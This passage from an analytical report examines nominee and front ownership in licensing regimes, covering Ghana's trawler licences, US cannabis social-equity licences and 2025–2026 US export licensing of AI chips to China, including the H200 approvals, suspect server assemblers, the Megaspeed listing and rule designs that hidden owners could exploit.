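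| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Strength as evidence of a hidden owner |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's audited accounts list the licence holder as one it controls | Few | Strong |
| A full set of contracts passes both profits and decisions to an investor | Temporary protection for a lender | Strong if the holder cannot realistically end them |
| A foreign government lists the vessel in a company's fleet | An old entry, or a sale by instalments | Fairly strong |
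| The vessel returns to its former owner after a few years | A buyer who failed to pay | Fairly strong if it happens repeatedly |
| Companies share an address or director | The same accountant or formation agent | Suggestive |
| The licence holder is too small to run the business | Out-of-date filings, or hired managers | Suggestive |
| The captain or shipyard is foreign | Hired expertise, or an ordinary purchase | Weak |

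Several weak signs of nominee ownership make a stronger case together only if they are independent. A Ghanaian who buys a Chinese trawler on credit may well hire a Chinese captain who knows the boat, so the captain's nationality adds little to the evidence from the credit purchase.

### Ghana's trawlers

Ghana's 2002 Fisheries Act reserved local trawling licences for vessels wholly owned by Ghanaians or the Ghanaian state, although foreigners could own up to half of a tuna vessel. The Environmental Justice Foundation, a British campaign group, has estimated that Chinese companies own about 90 per cent of the trawlers through local front companies. Its 2018 report, *China's hidden fleet in West Africa*, cited a statement that Chinese-funded vessels had about 95 per cent of the bottom trawling market. It also found that 102 of the 106 trawlers with active licences in 2015 had Chinese captains.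 These figures are good evidence of heavy Chinese involvement, but they do not establish who owned any particular boat.

For *At what cost?* (2021), the Environmental Justice Foundation used Ghana's published lists of licence holders to identify 52 local companies that had held trawler licences since 2015. It requested official records on 42 of them and received 37. Nearly half had forecast annual revenue of less than $1,000 when they were set up, and only one planned to employ more than ten people. A trawler needs far more money and crew than that. However, some of the companies were decades old, so their forecasts may have described an earlier business.

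The researchers then searched Chinese records for the same trawlers. China's agriculture ministry publishes lists of distant-water vessels due for inspection and of approved overseas fishing projects. Companies value this approval because it can qualify them for subsidies. The researchers checked the results against company websites, a commercial ship database and a Chinese register of overseas investments. They matched 57 of the 75 trawlers licensed at the end of 2019, about three quarters, to eight Chinese companies. The report repeats the 2018 estimate of 90 per cent for the whole fleet, which is about ten more trawlers than the researchers could match.

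Dialogue Earth's *Ghana weak penalties let trawlers off the hook* reached a similar result for part of the fleet, finding 17 of Ghana's Meng Xin trawlers on the Chinese ministry's public list. ODI, a British research institute, counts at least 107 Chinese-owned vessels in Ghana's domestic fleet, but this figure is harder to compare because that fleet also includes boats other than trawlers.

Ghana's rule concerns nationality and does not cap how many trawlers one owner may have, but the front companies still hid considerable concentration of ownership. No local company in the 2021 report had more than five trawlers, less than 7 per cent of the licensed fleet. Rongcheng Marine Fishery, the largest of the Chinese companies, had 18 active licences, or 24 per cent, and its trawlers were in the names of 11 Ghanaian companies. One of these, Danac Fisheries, also held licences for three trawlers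 that the researchers attributed to a rival Chinese company, so a nominee may serve more than one hidden owner.

### An annual report and four returning trawlers

The best evidence comes from Shandong Zhonglu, a Chinese state-controlled company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Yaw Addo Fisheries, a Ghanaian company, held the licences for two trawlers. In its annual report for 2014, Shandong Zhonglu described Yaw Addo as a "special purpose vehicle controlled by the Company" and said it exercised that control through operating leases. Shandong Zhonglu also included Yaw Addo's assets of 6.9 million yuan and debts of 17 million yuan in its own accounts. It had no obvious reason to claim a company it did not control, especially one that owed more than it owned. A search of Yaw Addo's shareholders would not have revealed the leases.

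Vessel histories provide another kind of evidence. Four trawlers named Lian Run moved from the Chinese flag to the Ghanaian flag in 2016 and 2017 and returned to China in 2019, when their Chinese operator renamed itself and its fleet. One reportedly left without notice to the Ghanaian authorities. Another appeared on Ghana's licence list in June 2020, although Guinea had licensed it in March as a Chinese vessel under its new name. The return of all four to the same company looks more like temporary use of Ghana's flag than a series of failed sales, though a local buyer's failure to pay might explain one return.

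That flag was valuable because local licences were cheap. Until the end of 2019, a licence for an average trawler in Ghana cost about $7,600 a year, while Guinea would have charged about $119,000 for a foreign trawler of the same size. Hidden ownership may also have kept fines low, since a court that sees only a small local company may set a smaller fine. Most illegal fishing offences carried a minimum fine of $1 million, but the owners of one of the Yaw Addo trawlers paid about $1,050 for offences that included dumping young fish and using illegal nets. They also forfeited a $60,000 bond for missing a hearing.

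### What the companies and ministers answered

One company, Global Marine Consult, gave a specific defence. It held the licences for two trawlers that investigators linked to Dalian Mengxin, a Chinese company. Edwin Ofori-Ani, one of Global Marine Consult's owners, replied that his company had bought the trawlers from Dalian Mengxin and was still paying for them, and that Dalian Mengxin held no shares. His reply appears in Global Voices' *The troubling connections between 'politically exposed persons' and Chinese companies* (2024), which carries an investigation by the news organisation iWatch Africa.

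Ofori-Ani's account is compatible with the records. In a hire-purchase deal the seller normally keeps legal title until the buyer pays the last instalment, so Dalian Mengxin could have listed the trawlers as its own during a real sale. To distinguish a sale from a front, an investigator would need to know the price, the payment history and how the profits were divided. A company that pays an ordinary price from its fishing income and ends up with the boat is a buyer, but if the instalments never end and take whatever the boat earns, the supposed seller is receiving the owner's profit.

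In FCWC's *Part two of this investigation explores the secretive networks committing fishery offences*, Daniel Owusu, the secretary of an industry association, said that only Ghanaians owned the companies managing the trawlers, and that the law permitted bareboat charters, in which a company rents a vessel without a crew. Steve Trent of the Environmental Justice Foundation replied that the 2002 Act prohibited foreign beneficial ownership. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ghana minister says most industrial fleets are under Chinese-Ghanaian joint ventures*, Mavis Hawa Koomson, the fisheries minister at the time, described most of the industrial fleets as Chinese-Ghanaian joint ventures and maintained that the law allowed them. Her statement confirms the Chinese stake, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that required trawlers to be fully Ghanaian-owned.

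### Ghana's new law

Ghana's *Fisheries and Aquaculture Act, 2025* keeps the nationality rule and requires much more evidence. An applicant must now declare the beneficial owners, show where the vessel's profits go, and submit either a bill of sale or the hire-purchase agreement. Beneficial owners include anyone who receives substantial economic benefits from a company or has significant influence over it, even through an informal agreement. If a licence holder gives false information, or takes more than three months to report a change of beneficial owner, the minister must suspend the licence on the regulator's advice. A first offence of falsifying a Ghanaian industrial vessel's documents carries a fine of $200,000 to $1 million.

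These rules would catch the Yaw Addo leases if officials obtained them. But the Act treats a vessel as Ghanaian when a Ghanaian company charters it without a crew. A Chinese owner could therefore keep the trawler and charge a rent that takes most of the profit, unless officials reject the charter. The Act leaves the conditions for approving charters to later regulations. It also defines "control" as setting the terms for harvesting resources, which suits fisheries management but is little help in identifying who runs a company.

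Enforcement against trawlers has so far mostly concerned how they fish. From April 2025 to March 2026, Ghana suspended the licences of four trawlers for repeated illegal fishing. According to Graña's *Pesqueros con la licencia retirada por pesca ilegal* (2026), two of them, Long Xiang 607 and 608, had a Ghanaian owner on paper, but the Outlaw Ocean Project, a group of investigative journalists, attributes them to a Chinese state company. Both remained on the European Union's list of approved suppliers during the suspension. ModernGhana's *Govt lifts ban on four fishing vessels after one-year suspension* (2026) reports that the ministry restored all four licences and told the operators to comply with the new Act. When the licences come up for renewal, there will be an early chance to see whether the ministry enforces the ownership rules.

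Illegal transfers of fish from trawlers to canoes in Ghana have almost stopped, according to SeafoodSource's *Despite reforms, Ghana's illegal bycatch problem persists, EJF report finds*, although courts still rarely follow through on other offences. That drop does not show that fronting has declined, because a trawler can obey every fishing rule and still have a hidden owner. Ghana's new investment law also makes it a crime to front for foreigners in sectors reserved for Ghanaians, as Clyde & Co's *Understanding Ghana's new investment law* (2026) explains.

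### Cannabis licences for people harmed by drug enforcement

Several American states that legalised cannabis reserved some business licences for people whom earlier drug enforcement had harmed. Applicants eligible for these "social equity" programmes often have little money, and the investors who have it do not qualify, so both have a reason to put an investor's business in an applicant's name. Missouri has taken back many of these licences, and New York defines ownership unusually broadly.

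In 2022, Missouri voters approved cannabis licences for small businesses that are majority-owned by eligible people. People can qualify through a past cannabis arrest or conviction, a low income, a disability from military service, or residence in an area with high poverty or many cannabis prosecutions. The state chose the first 48 licence holders by lottery in October 2023 from about 1,600 applications. Losing applicants could get their $1,500 fee back, so each losing entry cost an investor little beyond paperwork and recruitment. The Missouri Independent, a news site, linked one out-of-state company to hundreds of applications and reported that recruiters had advertised online for people who met the criteria.

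In the arrangements that the Missouri Independent described, the eligible person held a majority stake on paper, but contracts gave the investor most of the power and profit. As with other nominees, a loan and a cheap option to buy the majority stake can produce this result. A management agreement can also let the investor hire staff, choose suppliers and run the bank account.

Missouri reviews eligibility after the draw. It warned 11 of the first 48 winners that they could lose their licences and revoked nine. After a second lottery in 2024, it moved to revoke roughly two dozen more. These figures are high, but they include winners who simply failed to prove that they qualified, so they are not a count of nominees. Revocation also takes the licence from the person the programme was supposed to help, who may not have understood the contract, while the investor loses only the money already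 spent.

Under New York's cannabis rules, a "true party of interest" is a formal owner of the business, anyone with a right to a share of its revenue or profit, or anyone who controls it, including through a contract. A supplier or manager can count if the business pays them enough. Nobody may have an interest in more than three cannabis shops, so the definition also determines which shops count toward a person's limit.

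New York's definition has led to less enforcement than Missouri's eligibility reviews. In 2025 regulators accused a large processor on Long Island of renting out its licence to brands that had none of their own. That case did not concern an equity licence, and the state withdrew it in December, so it is still unclear how much evidence New York needs to prove that someone else is using a licence.

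### When financing becomes control

Investors have a good argument that licence winners need them. A cannabis shop can cost $1 million or more to open, and most banks have refused to lend to the industry because of federal drug law. Without funding, a licence earns nothing and may expire. Lending to a winner is also unusually risky, because a lender that doesn't meet the eligibility rule can't take over the licence and run it if the borrower defaults. A high interest rate, monthly accounts and a veto over new debt may be the least a sensible investor would accept. If regulators treated every such term as control, fewer people with convictions would probably own shops.

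Ghana's fisheries minister, Emelia Arthur, has made a similar point about trawlers. She said Ghanaians obtain licences and then turn to foreign partners because vessels are so expensive to buy and run (Abanonave, 2025, *Fisheries Ministry implements beneficial ownership rules to halt fronting*). She thought the main question was whether Ghana could help its citizens own vessels themselves.

In 2022 New York announced a $200 million public-private fund to help people with cannabis convictions, or their relatives, open 150 shops. The fund opened far fewer, and licence holders complained of large debts and interest of around 13 per cent. This supports the investors' claim that capital was scarce and expensive, even with government help, but it does not show that investors also needed the right to run the shops or buy them cheaply.

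An invented example shows how reasonable terms can together give an investor control. Suppose a shop sells $3 million of cannabis a year and makes $500,000 before paying its investor. The investor has lent it $1 million at 15 per cent, so interest takes $150,000 a year and leaves the licence holder $350,000. The investor also charges a management fee of 10 per cent of sales, or $300,000, and rents the shop its building for $50,000 a year above the market price. That leaves the licence holder nothing. If the shop is worth $2 million and still owes the $1 million loan, a 51 per cent stake is worth $510,000. With an option to buy that stake for $10,000, the investor can take almost all of its value too.

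The FCC's six questions about control of radio licences would expose most of this, but a regulator also has to ask whether the licence holder could leave the arrangement. A real borrower can repay early, refinance with another lender, dismiss the manager for bad work and sell to any eligible buyer at the market price. When the contracts block all these exits and the investor receives nearly all the profit, the licence holder is a nominee, even if each contract is common in business. An investor's veto over major debts would not be enough by itself, as the FCC accepted in *Baker Creek*.

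Missouri's investors could spend money on applications and contracts before officials had looked at either. If regulators reviewed the contracts before signing, regulators could strike out a one-sided option while the licence holder could still look for another lender. Once the shop has opened with the investor's money, regulators may only be able to revoke the licence or leave the investor in charge.

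## Hidden buyers in AI chip export licensing, 2025–2026

When an American company exports AI chips, the seller rather than the buyer applies for the licence. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, sends its applications to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. Each application names the customer and the companies that will handle the chips. A nominee only has to look acceptable in Nvidia's application and doesn't have to file anything itself. The company behind it may be one that BIS would refuse, or one that has already had its full allowance.

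### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for some chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of capacity in the export rules, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The H200 is an older chip, but it has about six times the performance of the chip the Trump administration had previously allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

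The rule makes licences scarce by limiting total sales. For each product, the TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the rule effectively limits the number of H200s Nvidia can export. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a think tank's estimate that Nvidia had sold around 2 million, which would leave about 1 million for China. Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. Even if BIS approved the maximum, about half of those orders would go unfilled. The limit rises by one chip for every two that Nvidia sells in the United States, but customers there can now choose between two newer generations.

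The rule does not limit how many chips one buyer may have, and officials dealt with that separately. The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer* reported that in March 2026 they were considering a cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with AMD's equivalent chips counting towards it. That was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had privately told Nvidia they wanted. By May, each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to sources quoted in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Customers could buy directly from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo.

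The rule also has eligibility conditions. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, the American list of organisations to which exports need a licence that officials usually refuse. The seller must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any users in China or seven other countries who will use the chips over the internet. An American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment, and it may not own a stake in any party to the sale or have a Chinese parent company.

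The rule therefore requires closer scrutiny of who owns the laboratory than of who owns the buyer. None of the certifications requires Nvidia to name the beneficial owners of a Chinese customer, or of the company that will build the chips into servers. BIS can ask for this information during its review, but an application can be complete without it.

President Trump also required the government to receive 25 per cent of the value of the sales. To allow the government to collect this payment, chips assembled in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The payment gives the government some of the licence rent, as Malaysia's charge for car import permits did. It didn't discourage many buyers, judging by the number of chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell.

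### 879,868 chips in 21 applications

Export licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a set of them, using a legal power to disclose them when secrecy would be against the national interest. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips, or 26 per cent of the total, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

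EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest approvals. The table totals the chips by parent company and shows each parent's share.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 17.0% |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 8.5% |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 8.5% |
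| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 307,868 in total | (included at left) | 35.0% |

The requests varied much more than the approvals. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that applications sought about 950,000 chips for Alibaba, of which 75,000 were approved. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. Tencent's two approvals were for exactly 75,000 each, so it had probably been told the limit or guessed it.

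Every application described the risk of diversion as "low", as the committee noted in a statement quoted in *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. The rating comes from the seller, who loses the sale if BIS refuses the licence. Because the rating is always the same, it also doesn't help officials decide which buyers to investigate first.

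Much of the news coverage concerned four buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are on a Pentagon list, separate from the Entity List, of companies with alleged links to China's military. Together they received approval for 272,000 chips, 31 per cent of the total. The Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025 and the other three in June 2026, after the approvals. Those three had also appeared briefly in February, on a version that the government withdrew. BIS approved all four companies under their own names or those of known subsidiaries, so they were not hidden buyers, though one can argue that BIS should have refused them.

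### How many chips reached China

The committee's tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the licences as "Approved, not shipped". Three days later, Khaleej Times' sources also said that Nvidia had not delivered any chips. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

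China caused most of the delay. Beijing has its own approval process for importing the chips and wants companies to buy Chinese ones. In January it cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to import more than 400,000 H200s, but the conditions were so restrictive that the companies weren't placing firm orders. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in August. It puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000, more than in the May tables, so BIS may have changed some licences afterwards.

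Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China then grew to $2.4 billion in the three months to the end of October, about 2.2 per cent of its data centre revenue. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, or 9 per cent of the number that BIS had approved by May. At $25,000, it would be 96,000. Adding the small sales of the previous quarter would not change these estimates much. Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones. No comparable sales figure is available for AMD.

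So a count of approvals greatly overstates how much computing capacity Chinese companies gained under the rule. The approvals are still useful for studying nominees because they show whom BIS was willing to accept.

### Two server assemblers with empty offices

Nvidia's applications named two little-known companies, New Matrix and Maginfra, as assemblers that would build H200s into servers for other companies. Neither was the final buyer. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation of the two companies carried by The Business Times, reports that BIS had approved them.

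New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026. When BIS approved it, its registered address was a compound outside Beijing where thousands of companies are registered on paper. It later moved its registration to an office in an industrial park, where a reporter found bare walls and hanging wires. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it. Its website named no staff and advertised no jobs. Two of its main owners also appear in the corporate records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm. The United States put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire companies with chip technology.

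At Maginfra's address, the reporter found a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. People working on the same floor had never seen anyone use it. Maginfra shares staff and patents with Inspur, a large server maker headquartered nearby. Inspur is on the Entity List for working with the Chinese military. Both companies have government shareholders.

From these documented facts, two analysts inferred that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road, and others concluded that Maginfra is an offshoot of Inspur. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House committee, called New Matrix and Maginfra "fake companies" and alleged that they were fronts for smuggling chips into China. He has published no evidence that either company received a chip and passed it on.

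The inference about Maginfra is better supported, since unrelated companies seldom share both patents and employees. The link between New Matrix and Wise Road is weaker, because an investor can own part of several businesses without taking instructions from any of them. To show control, an investigator would need to know who paid for New Matrix and who appoints its managers.

An empty registered office is weaker evidence that a company is not a real business than it may seem, because a company that assembles servers works in a factory and may use its registered office only as a postal address. New Matrix and Maginfra also had almost no H200s to assemble, since so few had reached China. But if they are real businesses, they should be able to produce a factory lease, a payroll and a contract with the customer whose chips they were going to handle. Maginfra did not respond to the New York Times.

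We also can't tell from two empty offices how many other assemblers would fail the same inspection, because the reporters presumably visited companies that already looked odd. RedState lists three more companies that Nvidia named as installers. One of them, Aivres Systems, has links to Inspur and had supplied Nvidia equipment to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling.

In a statement after the release, Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year, that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping. It did not defend the two companies. The Commerce Department replied that it was following the January rule, which imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" (Goel, 2026, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). A BIS spokesperson added that the agency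 had given Congress details of approved and rejected applications.

These answers leave out how officials checked the assemblers. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to watch for new customers with large orders, companies with little online presence, and addresses that do not fit the business. New Matrix met at least the last two descriptions. But the rules gave BIS limited reason to trace New Matrix's owners. The government had suspended the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and nobody has shown that Wise Road owns that much of New Matrix.

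### Megaspeed and the question of who owns it

The January rule did not govern Megaspeed's purchases, because the company bought its chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Its right to buy them depended on who owned it. Until the United States tightened its rules on overseas data centres in November 2026, a seller could ship advanced chips to an independent Singapore company without a licence. Shipping them to a company outside China whose parent was headquartered in China did require a licence, and BIS's default was to refuse it.

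Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, a Bloomberg figure repeated in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That made Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within about two years.

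American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to. In October 2025, Nvidia was still publicly denying that Megaspeed had ties to China. The investigators are looking at who owns Megaspeed and, separately, whether it sent chips to China. If a Chinese company secretly controls it, sales to it could have broken the rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. If its owners are independent, sending chips to China without a licence would still be illegal, but it would make Megaspeed a smuggler rather than a nominee.

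On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting chips. A finding of risk doesn't require proof that anyone diverted a chip or hid Megaspeed's ownership. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. The listing came less than two weeks after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. The timing suggests that publicity helped prompt the listing.

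Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had by then complained that Nvidia was selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). China calls the spying accusations groundless. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that Singapore is also investigating whether the company broke local laws.

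Eastland and Diaz report that one of the listed companies is a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips. In the spring, BIS had approved Alibaba's purchase of 75,000 chips for China, a few months before another part of the government's licensing system flagged the Singapore unit.

Specialists disagree about how much the listing will achieve. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that the listing lacks a designation BIS has used to reach foreign-made chips, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that other rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made, and that a listed company now faces a presumption of refusal. If so, the gap matters mainly for less powerful chips.

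### Straw purchasers in Operation Gatekeeper

The clearest legal outcome involves exporters who avoided licensing altogether. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a smuggling network. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping documents. The company received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the chips.

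Prosecutors also charged the owner of a New York technology company. He and others allegedly obtained chips through straw purchasers and intermediaries, who claimed the customers were in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. A third man, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, faced a related charge. The guilty pleas establish that Hsu and his company broke the law, but no court had tested the allegations about straw purchasers at the time of the announcement.

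A straw purchaser is a nominee for one transaction. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so BIS never learns of a buyer who poses as an American customer. As with Indonesia's import permits, the hidden buyer no longer needs the nominee once the goods arrive.

The amounts were small compared with what the licensing scheme allowed. $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each, or 7 per cent of one company's allowance of 75,000. On the day of the Justice Department's announcement, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. A company that BIS would approve could then buy chips lawfully and had less reason to risk smuggling. The change did not help companies on the Entity List or those that wanted far more than their allowance.

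### Ineligible buyers or concentrated licences?

Most of the evidence concerns eligibility. Hsu's case proves that chips left the United States illegally. The evidence on New Matrix and Maginfra supports a suspicion that blacklisted companies got approval through firms that were not blacklisted, and Megaspeed's eligibility depends on an unfinished investigation. Some less publicised cases show how hard it is to distinguish eligible buyers from ineligible ones.

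In April 2026 Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Hong Kong company. According to a New York Times investigation that RedState summarises, Alice Huang's sister has a significant stake in Lettall's parent company, and her presumed husband is an executive director there. A related company makes parts for Chinese radar and missiles. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and will not. An application is only a request, so the episode mainly casts doubt on Nvidia's screening. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed ten months earlier, yet it rated this sale low risk too.

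The New York Times reports that Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology had a licence to buy H200s. Its executives include relatives of the founder of another company, Range, and it partly operates from Range's data centre. Range provides computing services for a satellite programme run by a provincial defence bureau. If Range will use the chips, Yindun is a nominee. If Yindun rents space from Range and serves its own customers, it is an independent buyer despite the family ties. The data centre's records of who uses the servers would be better evidence of which is true than the family ties are.

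The licence tables show some concentration, but it is not hidden. ByteDance and Tencent together account for 34 per cent of the approved chips. Each received its AMD chips through a wholly owned subsidiary with a different name, so the list appears to show four buyers with 8.5 per cent each. Counting them as two buyers instead of four raises their contribution to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index from 291 points to 581. Under the cap that officials discussed in March, which counted Nvidia and AMD chips together, both companies would have been at twice the limit. Either the officials settled on a separate limit for each chipmaker, or they did not add the subsidiaries' chips to their parents'. The companies did not need to conceal anything in either case.

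Nobody has shown that a single hidden owner is behind several of the approved buyers, but the incentive exists. Alibaba wanted 950,000 chips and received 75,000, so it would need 12 more names with full allowances to make up the difference. There is no evidence that it has tried this. Using nominees would also be much more difficult and expensive than in a lottery for cellular licences, because each nominee would need approval from both the US and Chinese governments and a secure site with enough electricity for its chips. Chinese companies could also rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, which reduced the gain from using a nominee at home.

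The 307,868 chips approved for other buyers are the most likely place to find such an arrangement. If each approval in the table came from a separate application, the remaining 12 applications averaged about 26,000 chips. That average gives no sign of the bunching just below a cap that nominees tend to produce. Checking where the servers are installed and who uses them would be a better test, but so few chips have been delivered that investigators have had little to trace.

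## Which licence designs would let hidden owners gather compute or deployment rights

The chip licence records released so far do not show one hidden owner collecting several companies' allowances, so anyone assessing that risk has to work from the rules themselves. The older schemes suggest six conditions to look for:

- The licence rent is high.
- A cap or eligibility rule stops the hidden owner from openly acquiring more.
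- Eligible identities are cheap to create or hire.
- The holder can pass the use of the right to someone else.
- Officials cannot easily see who controls the holder.
- A holder who is caught is unlikely to lose the licence.

Two of these conditions matter most. Without a cap or eligibility rule, there is no reason to hire a nominee, and if the holder must use the right personally, as with the H-1B visa, a nominee has little to pass on. The other four affect how profitable fronting is, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

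### Small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to ration compute across most of the world. The rule let 18 close allies buy American AI chips without restriction, while BIS would normally refuse sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country was allocated 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States. Companies that met security standards could apply for their own limit of up to 320,000 chips over two years.

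BIS was to approve applications until a country's allocation ran out and refuse them afterwards. The provision, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set no maximum share for any one buyer, so a company that applied early could have openly taken most of a country's allocation. Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted* (2025) noted it was unclear how officials would apply the limits.

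Nominees would have been more useful for small orders. A buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips would not have counted towards the country's allocation. BIS would have counted purchases by ultimate parent, so ten subsidiaries of one company would have shared a single allowance, but ten companies with different owners on paper would have had one each. If each of those ten had bought the maximum in all three years, together they would have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than a country's entire allocation.

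The buyer had to certify that it had not exceeded its allowance. It had to name the people who signed the certificate but not the company's owners. Sellers had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping the chips, so officials could have searched the certificates for shared addresses or signatories, but only after the chips had left.

At $30,000 a chip, a full allowance would have cost about $51 million a year. Forming a company costs almost nothing by comparison, but the hidden owner would have had to trust each nominee with that hardware. Finding ten reliable nominees would therefore have been much harder than forming ten shell companies, and the hidden owner would probably have needed loans and options to stop the nominees from keeping the chips.

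In May 2025, shortly before enforcement was due to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how buyers would have responded. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

### Adding up the stakes of listed owners

The Affiliates Rule deals with a different problem: a company on the Entity List can trade through an unlisted one. BIS used to apply a listing to a company's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, unless it listed those too. A listed company could therefore trade through a new subsidiary until BIS found it and issued another rule to list it.

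The Affiliates Rule automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. In an example from the Federal Register (2025), listed companies A and B own 35 and 15 per cent of company C. Their stakes add up to 50 per cent, so C is covered. If C owns half of company D, D is also covered, even though multiplying the stakes through the chain gives A and B a combined share of only 25 per cent.

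This is a strict way of adding up shares, but it leaves out control by other means. If listed firms control a company through board seats or management rights but own less than half of it, the company is not automatically covered (National Law Review, 2026). BIS treats such ties as a warning sign that the exporter must investigate. It also asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold, though a lower one would still miss hidden owners who hold no shares.

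The Affiliates Rule has hardly been tested, because BIS suspended it six weeks after it took effect on 29 September 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS gave no reason of its own for the latest extension, which matches an extension of the truce. If ownership checks depend on trade talks, a hidden owner may reasonably expect to escape the checks.

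The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) that the pause would reduce licence applications by 245 in a year. This small number doesn't measure how many companies the rule would cover, because many exporters would give up a sale rather than apply for a licence they expected BIS to refuse.

### How renting separates the holder from the user

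A company can use an AI chip without owning it or being in the same country by renting processing time from a data centre. It sends its data and software over the internet and receives the results, while the data centre keeps the chips and may hold every licence it needs. A company barred from buying the chips can therefore use them openly through a genuine business, without the nominee that a hidden owner needed to hold the licence in most of the older schemes.

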